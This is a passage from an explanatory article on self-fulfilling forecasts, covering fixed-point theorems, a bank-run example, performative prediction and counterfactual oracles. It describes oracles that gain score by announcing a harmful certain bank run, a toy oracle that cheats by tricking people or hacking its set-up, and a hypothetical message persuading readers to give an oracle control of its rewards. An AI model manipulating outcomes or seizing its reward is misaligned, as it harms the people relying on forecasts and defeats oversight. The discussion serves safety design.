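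For the contrarian program with a threshold of 0.5, a q below 0.5 permits only 1, and a q above 0.5 permits only 0. At 0.5 everything from 0 to 1 is permitted. On a graph, this fills the jump with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at 0.5. The general argument goes like this:

1. List every possible question. A candidate oracle is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, giving the probability of a yes to each question.
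2. With a candidate in place, each program outputs 1 with some definite probability. For each question, the rules then permit only 1, only 0, or anything in between.
3. The lists that obey these rules form a non-empty, convex set. Small changes to the candidate change the programs' probabilities only slightly, so the sets fit together as Kakutani's theorem requires.
4. By a version of the theorem for infinitely many dimensions, some candidate belongs to its own set. That candidate obeys the rules when the programs consult it, so it is a reflective oracle.

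The full construction, which no computer can carry out, also covers programs that may never stop, under looser rules. If a computer could calculate the oracle's odds, even roughly, then by Kleene's theorem a contrarian program could calculate the odds of a yes to the question about itself. It could then output 0 if its result was 0.5 or more, and 1 otherwise. Its output would be certain, so the rules would require a definite answer, and that answer would contradict the calculated odds. A reflective oracle can exist only because programs get the result of each toss and cannot calculate the odds.

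The proof also doesn't determine a unique oracle. If a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1, then outputs 1 on a yes and 0 on a no, both answers are self-consistent.

### The bank run, and when there is only one answer

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a run on a bank. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the probability of a run becomes

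f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

f(p) equals p only when the product subtracted from p is zero, which requires one of its factors to be zero. This happens at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the only self-consistent forecasts. For instance, f(0.1) = 0.1 − 1.5 × 0 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.1.

| Forecast | Probability of a run after the forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
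| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.946 |

Forecasts between 0.1 and 0.6 turn out too high, and forecasts between 0.6 and 0.9 turn out too low. The three self-consistent forecasts (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9) are equally accurate as probabilities, though the bank would much prefer 0.1. An oracle's training or search method determines which one it gives.

A theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922 gives a condition under which f has exactly one fixed point. The condition is that f is a contraction, meaning that for some fixed number L below 1, the outcomes of any two forecasts are never further apart than L times the distance between the forecasts. Repeated correction then approaches the fixed point from any starting point. There can't be two fixed points, because f would leave the distance between them unchanged, and a contraction has to shrink it.

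Royce's map of England is a contraction, because it shrinks all distances by a factor of a thousand. The maps within maps converge on one point, the only point on the map that lies on the place it represents. The company's profit function, 4.2 + 0.6p, is also a contraction, with L = 0.6. Rochberg suggested adding up people's reactions to one another's reactions as an infinite series. For this company the series is 4.2 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 4.2/0.4 = 10.5, which is the self-consistent forecast.

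The bank-run function is not a contraction, because for forecasts between 0.3 and about 0.77, a small increase in the forecast raises the probability of a run by more than that increase, up to about 1.25 times as much. Weakening the forecast's influence can remove the extra self-consistent forecasts. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a power cut stops all the depositors from seeing the forecast, and that a run then has a probability of 0.2. The overall probability of a run becomes 0.7f(p) + 0.06. Its largest slope is about 0.87, so there is only one self-consistent forecast, at about 0.15.

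Many real forecasts may have much less influence than this. Rochberg cites a 1960s review of research on polls and early election results. The review found no evidence of a large net effect on election outcomes, though it couldn't rule out small ones. If f is nearly flat, it is a contraction, and its only fixed point is close to the baseline.

If f is a contraction, there is exactly one answer, but this can also be true when f isn't a contraction. For example, if f is continuous and a higher forecast always lowers the outcome, there is exactly one answer however strongly people react, because a falling curve can cross the rising diagonal only once. There can be more than one answer only if forecasts partly fulfil themselves. Similarly, in Palacio-Vera's model, groups with a significant share of hermits have a single stable equilibrium, while groups made up almost entirely of trackers can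 fulfil whatever they expect.

### When the answer is a text

Barrow's objection is much stronger if people want a report from the oracle, not just a number. Vote counts have an order, with 41 between 40 and 42, but there is no natural halfway point between two reports. So neither the intermediate value theorem nor Brouwer's theorem applies to a plain list of possible texts.

Suppose the oracle must choose one of N possible reports. For each report t, let g(t) be the report that would correctly describe what happens after people read t. A report is self-consistent if g(t) = t. A contrarian reader can ensure that none exists. If readers reacted so erratically that each g(t) was in effect an independent random choice from the N reports, the chance of having no self-consistent report would be (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% when N is large. There would be about a 63% chance of at least one, but finding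 it among 10^4000 possible reports could be hopeless. Real readers are neither perfect contrarians nor random, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Choosing reports at random restores continuity, because the odds can vary smoothly. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees odds at which the oracle issues each report exactly as often as that report would have been correct. But this may be of little use to a reader. For the box with two lights, the oracle would type "red" and "green" equally often and be wrong every time.

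Publishing the probability of every possible report would also restore continuity, if readers reacted smoothly to those probabilities. But nobody could read 10^4000 numbers, and a readable summary would be another text.

A vague report can easily be self-consistent. "Share prices will change" will probably be true whatever investors do after reading it, and an empty report contains no false claims. It is harder to find a report that is still true after people read it and detailed enough to be useful. The oracle could fix the wording and leave blanks for a few numbers, as in "The company will earn __ this quarter, and its share price will be __." If readers' reactions change continuously with the numbers, and each number has a minimum and a maximum, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent way to fill the blanks. The fixed wording still has to be true whichever numbers the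 oracle puts in.

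## Which self-consistent answer an oracle gives

The bank run has three self-consistent forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but the newspaper can print only one number. Nothing about the bank determines which of the three it prints, so that depends on the procedure that produces the forecast, even if its designers never considered the choice. Some procedures produce a number that isn't self-consistent.

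### Feeding each answer back in

One simple procedure is to print a guess in the simulated newspaper, simulate how likely a bank run then becomes, and use that probability as the next guess. Starting from 0.5, the guesses go to 0.476, 0.446, 0.410 and 0.367, fall to 0.116 after ten rounds, and approach 0.1. Starting from 0.7, they go to 0.718, 0.738 and 0.759, reach 0.880 after ten rounds, and approach 0.9.

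The slope of f at a self-consistent forecast shows whether nearby guesses move towards it or away from it. Differentiating f gives

f′(p) = 1 − 1.5(3p² − 3.2p + 0.69),

which is 0.4 at p = 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. Close to 0.1, each round therefore shrinks the error in the guess to about 40% of its previous size, and close to 0.9 to about 64%. Close to 0.6, each round makes the error 22.5% larger. A guess of exactly 0.6 would stay put, but a rounding error would grow tenfold in about 11 rounds and carry the guess away.

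Every starting guess below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and every guess above it leads to 0.9. Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to a fixed point its basin of attraction. If two oracles had identical simulated Earths but one started at 0.59 and the other at 0.61, the first would leave the bank with a 10% chance of a run and the second with a 90% chance, and both forecasts would be accurate.

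The baseline is a natural starting guess because it describes the bank before the oracle has any influence. In the earlier power-cut example, the baseline of 0.2 leads to 0.1. If rumours had already raised the baseline to 0.65 and depositors still reacted to forecasts in the same way, the procedure would have led to 0.9. Starting from the baseline tends to exaggerate whatever was already likely, which harms a bank that is already in trouble.

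*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a shortcut that finds the self-consistent forecast from two rounds when the reaction function is a straight line. The company's profit forecasts, starting from the baseline, were 6, 7.8 and 8.88. The first step is 1.8 and the second is 1.08, so the slope is 1.08/1.8 = 0.6. The part of the profit that doesn't depend on the forecast is 7.8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.2, and the self-consistent forecast is 4.2/(1 − 0.6) = 10.5.

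The bank-run function is not a straight line, but a designer might still use the shortcut to save time. From a first guess of 0.5, the shortcut gives 0.602, and further uses converge on 0.6. Plain repetition from the same guess, with the same simulated Earth, gives 0.1.

### Retraining on what happened

People who have no simulated Earth can do something similar with the real one by publishing forecasts, waiting for the outcomes, training the model on the new data and publishing again. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced a framework for studying this process. Here θ denotes a model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model, and R(θ, D) is its expected loss on data from D.

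A model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that θ itself produces:

R(θ, D(θ)) ≤ R(θ′, D(θ)) for every θ′.

It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would produce:

R(θ, D(θ)) ≤ R(θ′, D(θ′)) for every θ′.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, a probability forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent. Under such a rule, the true probability is the only best report. If a forecast of p makes the probability of a bank run f(p), and that probability then stays fixed whatever the forecaster says, the best report is f(p). So p is the best report only if p = f(p).

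The 2020 paper also proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1, where ε limits how far the data shift per unit change in the parameters, β limits how much a shift in the data changes the gradient of the loss, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single probability and squared error, β equals γ and ε is the steepest slope of f, so the condition requires f to be a contraction, which the bank-run function is not.

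A stable model can look better than it is. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never count against it. Suppose a newspaper has forecast 0.6 for many banks like this one, and 60% of them have had runs. Its average penalty under squared error is 0.24, whereas a forecast of 0.9 would have had a penalty of 0.33 on the same records, so the newspaper sees no reason to change. But if it printed 0.9, runs would become more common and the penalty would fall to 0.09. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which is fitting the data as they are, from *steering*, which is changing the data to make them easier to fit. Switching to 0.9 raises the penalty on the old data by 0.09, but the resulting change in the data then lowers it by 0.24.

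Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe an employment office that predicts who is at high risk of long-term unemployment and saves its best training courses for people at moderate risk. Those at high risk then stay unemployed, partly because they never got a course, and the prediction looks accurate. In earlier work on Swiss records, the two found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective courses, although these workers stood to gain the most. The office could not detect this mistake by checking only whether its predictions came true.

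Some retraining procedures do reach the same answer from any starting point. Hardt studies outcomes that combine a "stable signal", such as a video's quality, with a multiple of the model's own prediction. If that multiple is too large, ordinary retraining diverges, but a penalty on large predictions can make it converge wherever it starts. For a penalty of δ times the square of the prediction, the company's forecast settles at 4.2/(1 + δ − 0.6). With δ = 0.2 this is 7, but announcing 7 leads to a profit of 8.4. The penalty can therefore make retraining converge, but it also makes the forecast false.

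That drawback matters a lot to someone who asks an oracle what will happen, though it may not matter to a video site, which only needs its predictions in the right order. Hardt's main results also concern straight-line responses, which normally have only one self-consistent answer, so we can't use them to decide which forecast the newspaper should print.

### How hard stable answers are to find

For a single probability, finding a self-consistent answer is easy if f is continuous, because the designers can keep halving an interval in which f(p) − p changes sign. It can be much harder for a report with hundreds of interacting numbers. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary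 game (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone). Computer scientists don't expect to discover an efficient method for finding one in general. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and a straight-line response.

This is a worst-case result, and finding self-consistent reports about the economy may be easier. Still, it means that a faithful simulated Earth would not by itself make long self-consistent reports easy to find.

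Choosing at random among several models avoids the problem. In the earlier example, the box flashes red if the forecast probability of red is below 0.5, and green otherwise. A forecaster who retrains only on the latest flash alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A forecaster who uses the average of all past flashes, starting at 0, forecasts 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on. Someone who announces a random pick from a long list of these forecasts will nearly always announce a number close to 0.5, and the box will flash red about half the time. No single forecast would have done noticeably better on those flashes, so the mixture is approximately stable, even though no single forecast is.

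*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that this works however people respond to the forecasts. The method for producing the list only has to be a *no-regret* algorithm, meaning that its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. A follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), reduces the number of models that have to be deployed. That number grows roughly in proportion to d log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted error. Halving the permitted error therefore adds a fixed number of deployments, whereas with earlier methods it multiplied the number. Each deployment on a simulated Earth is another 9-hour simulation, so this saves a lot of time. The guarantee assumes a convex loss, which squared error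 on a single probability satisfies but the training loss of a large neural network generally doesn't.

Stable mixtures can also be nearly worthless as forecasts. Perdomo gives an example in which an event's probability is 0.01 above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5, and 0.01 below it for higher ones. Mixing equally between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as forecast. But its average penalty is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast can get here. Announcing 0 gives the event a 1% chance and announcing 1 gives it a 99% chance, so either forecast makes the outcome nearly certain and has a penalty of only 0.01.

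### A score that counts the answer's influence

An oracle that chooses the answer with the best expected score, influence included, is looking for the performatively optimal answer. Oesterheld and colleagues study what such an oracle would say. One of the rules they use is the quadratic score, which for a yes-or-no question equals 1 minus twice the squared-error penalty. If the forecast is p and the event then has probability q, the expected score is

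1 − 2[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²].

For the bank run, q is f(p). At p = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, so the score is 0.82.

| Forecast | Probability of a bank run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The oracle gets its best score, 0.892, by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is false, since the bank escapes 5.4% of the time, and it is also the most harmful thing the newspaper could print. The best low forecast, about 0.03, scores only slightly less, at 0.844, and leaves the bank with a 92% chance of avoiding a run. An oracle that maximizes its score will therefore announce a certain run, even if it has no goal of making the bank fail.

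Under the quadratic score, an accurate forecast of p scores p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at 0.5 and highest at 0 and 1, so an oracle scores better when the outcome is more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, even if an oracle could give only self-consistent answers, one that lies between two others would never score highest under a strictly proper score, which rules out 0.6 here. The quadratic score would leave 0.1 and 0.9 tied, and a small change in how depositors react could make either one score higher.

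Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that a powerful predictor could push the world towards predictable outcomes much worse than a bank run, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. The predictor would need far more influence than a newspaper has, but its incentive would be the same one that favours announcing 1 here.

#### Why the best-scoring answer is usually false

A little calculus shows why the best-scoring answer and the self-consistent answer come apart. The expected penalty for announcing p simplifies to f(p) − 2p·f(p) + p². At the best forecast, unless it is 0 or 1, the derivative must be zero, which gives

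p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5).

The left side is the forecast's error, so the error equals the slope of the reaction function multiplied by the forecast's distance from 0.5. The best forecast can be exactly true only if the slope there is zero or the forecast is 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for smooth, strictly proper scores. For a reaction function drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the probability that an optimal forecast strictly between the extremes is self-consistent is zero.

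This happens even when people's reactions are mild and there is only one self-consistent answer. Suppose f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6). The self-consistent answer is 0.6, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.4 points to the outcome. The best-scoring forecast is 0.8, and announcing it gives the event a probability of 0.68. If the slope is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the best-scoring forecast is 1, and the event has a probability of 0.8. An oracle can therefore be badly wrong even where repeated rounds would quickly converge on the self-consistent answer.

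The same formula limits the size of the error. A forecast is never more than 0.5 away from 0.5, so under the quadratic score the error is at most half the steepest slope. If a one-point change in the forecast never changes the outcome's probability by more than 0.1 points, the error is at most 5 percentage points. Under the logarithmic score, the error is at most about 0.22 times the steepest slope, or roughly 2 points in this case. These errors may be small enough to ignore when a forecast has little influence on the outcome.

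#### Can a better score fix this?

For questions with two possible outcomes, changing the score can reduce the error. Under a general proper score, the 0.5 in the limit on the error becomes a quantity that depends on how the score's rewards vary with p. With an exponential score, whose rewards grow like e^(Kp), the error is at most the slope divided by K. Someone who knows a limit on the slope can therefore make the error as small as they like by choosing a large enough K.

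A large K makes the score penalize errors in some forecasts far more than in others. If the slope can be as high as 1 and the designers want errors below 0.01, K has to be 100. A small mistake when the true probability is 2/3 is then penalized about 17 million times as much as the same mistake when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. An AI trained on such a score might barely learn to predict probabilities near 1/2 accurately. They also prove that every score with this kind of guarantee has the same defect.

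With three or more outcomes, even this repair fails. For three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and the score for accurate forecasts forms a bowl over it. Some contour of the bowl must have a nearly straight stretch, and a forecaster who misreports along that stretch loses little. If people react to the misreport in a way that moves the true probabilities to where the bowl is higher, the forecaster gains more than it loses. Oesterheld and colleagues construct such a reaction for every proper score. Their proof guarantees only a small error, roughly 0.013 times the slope when the slope is small, so it rules out a perfect repair, but some scores may still do fairly well.

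They also simulated how large the errors might be under the quadratic score. For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them; the other 52 took too long. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, which is about the same as overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. Because the reaction functions were random and not based on data about real readers, the simulations show that sizeable errors are easy to produce but don't measure how often they would occur.

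### Does ordinary training reward influence?

All this assumes that the oracle considers its own influence when choosing an answer. One objection is that nobody trains predictors this way. In ordinary supervised learning, developers adjust the model to better predict outcomes that have already happened. The adjustment treats each outcome as fixed, even if an earlier forecast helped cause it.

In the bank run example, the oracle's answer depends on whether training accounts for the forecast's effect on depositors. Suppose the newspaper currently announces 1, so that 94.6% of such banks have runs. If training treats those outcomes as fixed, the derivative of the penalty is 2(1 − 0.946) = 0.108. Lowering the forecast then reduces the penalty, so training moves it down towards 0.9. The full derivative also includes the forecast's effect on depositors, which contributes −0.265 and brings the total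 to −0.157. An oracle that followed the full derivative would stay at 1, because raising the forecast would reduce the penalty but 1 is already the maximum.

So ordinary training, if it keeps collecting new outcomes, behaves much like the repeated rounds in the simulated Earth and settles on 0.1 or 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly show that repeated gradient descent leads to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions, and that prediction markets produce nearly self-consistent ones if no single trader has much weight. They think such forecasters would probably be safer than ones that optimize for the best score, because the choice among self-consistent answers would depend on accidents such as the starting point rather than a goal.

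The objection holds for the training step itself. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model try different answers and reinforce the ones that score well, because those scores already reflect the answers' effects. Hudson lists other ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence.

A capable model might learn to search by considering several possible answers, estimating how well each would score and giving the one with the highest estimate. Training would not need to reward influence directly if it produced a model that compares answers by their expected scores and understands that people will read them.

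Developers also select among models. Imagine a second bank for which ordinary training settles on a forecast of either 0.2 or 0.9. A developer trains twenty models from different starting points, and some end up at each forecast. The models that forecast 0.2 score 0.68, and those that forecast 0.9 score 0.82. If the developer keeps only the highest-scoring models, the ones left are those whose forecasts make a bank run likely, although no training step took the forecasts' influence into account. Competition between companies could have the same effect if customers prefer the forecaster with the best record.

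Which answer an oracle gives also depends on what the model does in situations unlike its training. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained only on historical data, in which its own answers never affected anything. An oracle that ignores its influence and one that exploits it would give the same answers on those data and get the same training score, so the difference would appear only after people started to rely on the oracle. They argue that an oracle that ignores every connection between its answer and the world would be safest, but they don't expect training to produce one by default, and they know of no way to make it more likely.

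These replies show that influence could shape an oracle's answers without anyone intending it. They don't show how likely this is, which probably depends on the system. A small model that retrains every night on the latest traffic has little scope to work out how its forecasts affect drivers. A system that can reason about its own role, and that developers picked from many candidates for its accuracy, has much more. Developers can remove the link between answers and training outcomes by scoring only answers that nobody read, which is the idea behind the counterfactual oracle.

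### When nobody scores the simulated Earth

Designers could build a faithful simulated Earth, solve f(p) = p and print the solution without ever scoring the oracle's answers. No score would then pull the answer towards predictable outcomes, but the solving method would still have to stop at one of the three solutions.

Suppose the designers search by halving and first test a forecast of 0.5. They get 0.476, which is below the forecast, so they keep the lower half and eventually arrive at 0.1. If they had tested 0.7 first, they would have got 0.718, kept the upper part and arrived at 0.9. Both searches give correct answers, but neither would reveal that other solutions exist.

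A more careful team could test all 101 whole percentages and find 10%, 60% and 90%, but it would then need a tie-break. Printing the lowest answer gives the bank its best chance for this question. If the newspaper instead asks how likely the bank is to *avoid* a run, the self-consistent answers are 10%, 40% and 90%, and the lowest means a 90% chance of a run. The same simulated Earth with the same tie-break would therefore lead to a 10% or a 90% chance of a run, depending on how the newspaper worded its question.

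## Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

The newspaper can avoid choosing between 10%, 60% and 90% by asking how likely a bank run would be if nobody read its forecast. In the power-cut example, the probability of a run was 20% when depositors couldn't see the forecast. That is the only correct answer to the new question, however many self-consistent forecasts there are. The wording no longer matters either, because asking how likely the bank is to avoid a run gives 80%. Printing 20% changes the probability of a run to about 16%, so the forecast is slightly too high for the real depositors, who do read it.

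Asking an AI what would happen if nobody read its answer isn't enough to make it predict that. If developers score its answers against what happened after people read them, they train it to predict the world in which its answers are read. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to avoid this problem. Developers score it only when nobody reads its answer.

### How the design works

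1. Somebody asks about a quantity F, such as a company's profit this quarter, and the oracle produces an answer o.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. Suppose it does so 1% of the time.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and switch it off. Only then do they read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the quarter to end, looks up the profit in a source chosen beforehand, and gives the oracle a reward S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

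If E stands for an erasure, and I_E is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, the reward is I_E × S(F, o).

The oracle must not be able to predict what the random device will do. If it could tell that people were going to read a particular answer, it would score zero whatever it said, so it would have no incentive to be accurate in the cases people see.

In the company example, earnings are 6 if nobody reads the forecast and 4.2 + 0.6p if people read a forecast of p. If the penalty is squared error, then after an erasure an answer of 6 has no penalty, while an answer of 10.5 has a penalty of 4.5² = 20.25, or about 0.2 averaged over all occasions. A published forecast of 10.5 would be exactly right, but the oracle gets no credit for that.

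Manipulating readers doesn't earn the oracle a higher reward, for the same reason. Suppose some message would persuade any reader to let the oracle take control of its own rewards. By the time people read it, the operators have already given the oracle a reward of zero and switched it off. If an erasure happens, the message persuades nobody, and the automatic system treats it as a bad profit forecast. As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one such message exists. They also assume that it can't tamper with the automatic system and that it cares only about its reward for the current question. Critics have questioned these last two assumptions.

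*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains the design with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the world and another from the world to the reward, so the system can raise its reward by changing the world. When people read the counterfactual oracle's answer, the reward is always zero, so the arrow from the world to the reward disappears. When an erasure happens, the arrow from the answer to the world disappears. The oracle therefore can never gain reward by changing the world with its answer.

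### Why the unread forecast scores best

The expected reward for an answer o is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E].

The oracle can't change P(E), the probability of an erasure, so the best answer is the one with the highest expected score after an erasure. Nobody reads the answer in that case, so F doesn't depend on it:

E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o.

Call this expected value m. A proper scoring rule guarantees honest reporting only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, and the erasure makes that true. For squared error, the expected penalty is

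E[(F − o)² | E] = Var(F | E) + (m − o)².

The variance is the same for every answer, and the other term is zero only when o = m, so the best answer is m, the expected profit given that nobody reads the forecast.

The same holds for a whole family of scores. Given any smooth, strictly convex function g, meaning one whose graph always bends upwards, Armstrong and O'Rourke use

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

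After an erasure, the expected score is g(o) + (m − o)g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to the graph of g at o. Because g bends upwards, its graph lies above each tangent except at the point of contact. The expected score is therefore at most g(m), with equality only when o = m.

People can also use this family to ask for the most likely outcome and its probability together. Suppose that, if nobody reads the answer, three candidates have a 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 chance of winning an election. The oracle names one of them and gives a probability, and g(o) is o². If it gives that candidate's true probability, its expected score is the probability squared, which is 0.25, 0.09 or 0.04 for the three candidates. The oracle does best by naming the favourite and giving 0.5.

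People can ask only questions whose true answers the automatic system can find out after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors would test the treatment even when an erasure left them without a forecast. After an erasure, people also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which they read the second one's answer.

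### What the forecast tells a reader

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, the 26 companies would earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0 if nobody saw a forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its only input was the company in question, and it learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased before anyone saw it. Its error fell to zero in those episodes. The error never got close to zero when the public saw the forecasts, because the network was learning to predict what the companies would earn if nobody saw a forecast.

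Under the experiment's rule, a company that would earn b without a forecast earns 0.7b + 0.6b = 1.3b after a forecast of b. The self-consistent forecast is 1.75b.

| Profit if nobody reads a forecast (the oracle's answer) | Profit after the oracle publishes that answer | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

A fully trained oracle's published forecasts are too low by 3.75 on average across all 26 companies. But they put the companies in the right order, since all three columns rise together. An investor who only wants to know which company will earn most can therefore rely on them. The order is right because every company reacts to publicity in the same way. If forecasts boosted some companies much more than others, the order could be wrong too.

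The investor could also correct the figure. People read most of the oracle's forecasts, so there are plenty of records showing that profits usually come out 30% higher than forecast. Knowing this, the investor can privately expect 7.8. But publishing the corrected figure would restart the rounds of correction that lead to 10.5, the answer to the self-referential question that the design was meant to avoid.

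### Four oracles on one curve

In 2019 Armstrong compared the counterfactual oracle with three other designs on an invented problem. On each turn, an oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, and the outcome then follows a normal distribution with mean f(x), where

- f(x) = 2x + 2 if x is at most −1,
- f(x) = x + 1 if x is between −1 and 1,
- f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 if x is at least 1.

The self-consistent answers are −2 and 4. Repeatedly correcting the answer moves it away from −2, where the slope is 2, and towards 4, where the slope is about −0.83. The standard deviation of the outcomes is 0 for announcements up to −2.5, 1 for those between −2.5 and 1, and x for those above 1. The exception is a tiny region around 2.5, which represents the oracle cheating by tricking people or hacking the set-up to get a perfect score.

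The first design ignores its own influence on the outcome. It begins with a random guess and then announces the average of all the outcomes so far. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs, each 10,000 turns long, it settled on 4, where the outcomes are so noisy that the average squared error is 16. In the other 30.7%, it got stuck at −5, the lowest number allowed. Announcing −5 leads to an outcome of −8, which gives a squared error of 9. In both cases, the oracle had been more accurate early on, while it was still learning.

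Another design takes its influence into account but can announce only the 11 whole numbers. It tries them in rotation for 1,000 turns, then keeps announcing the one with the lowest average error. It chose −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in 49.7%. Both have an average squared error of 1, because announcing −2 leads to outcomes that vary but average −2, while announcing −3 always leads to −4.

Armstrong then let the same procedure choose among 101 numbers, spaced 0.1 apart. The best honest announcement is now −2.5, with a squared error of 0.25. But the list also includes 2.5, and once the oracle found that number, it announced nothing else.

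On one turn in ten, the counterfactual oracle's announcement is erased and the world receives a 0 instead. The average outcome on those turns is f(0) = 1. The oracle announces the average of the outcomes after erasures, which soon settles on 1. When people read this 1, the average outcome is f(1) = 2, so the forecast is 1 too low. This gap contributes 1 to the average squared error and the noise contributes another 1, for a total of 2.

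| Design | Answer | Average squared error when people read the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blind to its influence | 4 or −5 | 16 or 9 |
| Coarse answers | −2 or −3 | 1 |
| Fine answers | 2.5, by cheating | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 |

Anyone who chose an oracle by its record would choose the one that cheats. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to announce 2.5, because on the turns that count, the world receives 0 whatever the oracle announced. Like the blind oracle, it ignores its own influence when it computes averages, but this is not a mistake because it averages only over turns on which it has no influence.

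Once people read its answers, though, it is less accurate than the coarse-answer oracle, whose short list of possible answers is itself a safety measure. Armstrong chose the curve to bring out these behaviours, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often real systems would show each one.

### Training without rewards

The design doesn't need a reward. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) replaces the reward-seeking oracle with a predictor that receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. After each erasure, the operators add a marker to the series before the next observation. To get an answer for people to read, they ask what would come next if the marker had just appeared. For the company, a well-trained predictor gives 6.

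The operators can also ask without assuming the marker. The only accurate answer is then the self-consistent one, 10.5, which is 4.5 higher than the unread forecast because publishing it would add that much to the profit. Armstrong suggests using such comparisons to estimate how manipulative a forecast might be. For the bank, the result would depend on which self-consistent forecast the predictor gave. The unread forecast is 0.2, so the difference would be −0.1 if the predictor gave 0.1 and 0.7 if it gave 0.9.

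*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) gives a similar account in machine learning terms. In supervised learning, developers compare a model's output with the correct answer, called a label. On Dai's reading, an erasure means that the developers have picked the current episode for training.

The label must not depend on the model's output, so developers keep the output in a protected system until they have the label. Whoever produces the label may look at the question. *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?*, a contribution to an online discussion, simplifies this to the rule that nobody should look at a forecast that will become training data until its outcome is known. In the bank example, training only on forecasts that nobody read leads to a forecast of 0.2 from any starting point, rather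 than 0.1 or 0.9.

Dai also requires developers to keep training the oracle for as long as people use it, so that it can adapt when the world changes, and to pick the training episodes at random. Christiano had explained the reason for random selection in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Suppose developers trained a model only on forecasts for tiny companies that no investor follows. It might do well on those and behave quite differently when asked about a large bank. If they instead pick episodes at random after the model has answered, and it can't predict which ones they will pick, the training episodes are a fair sample of all its episodes. A model that does well on them should also do well when people read its answers.

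This guarantee is statistical. If 1% of answers go to training, people read about 99 bad answers for every bad one that the developers can use to correct the model. Dai lists several other dangers that the design leaves open, and thinks it was wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call it safe.

The training is also slow and expensive, as Rubi and Johannes point out, and it discards what the developers could have learned from the answers that people read. If an office asks 400 questions a quarter and 1% of the answers are erased, it gets only four training examples in that time. Raising the rate to 10% gives it 40 examples, but its staff go without those 40 answers.

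### Leaving the answer unread in a simulated Earth

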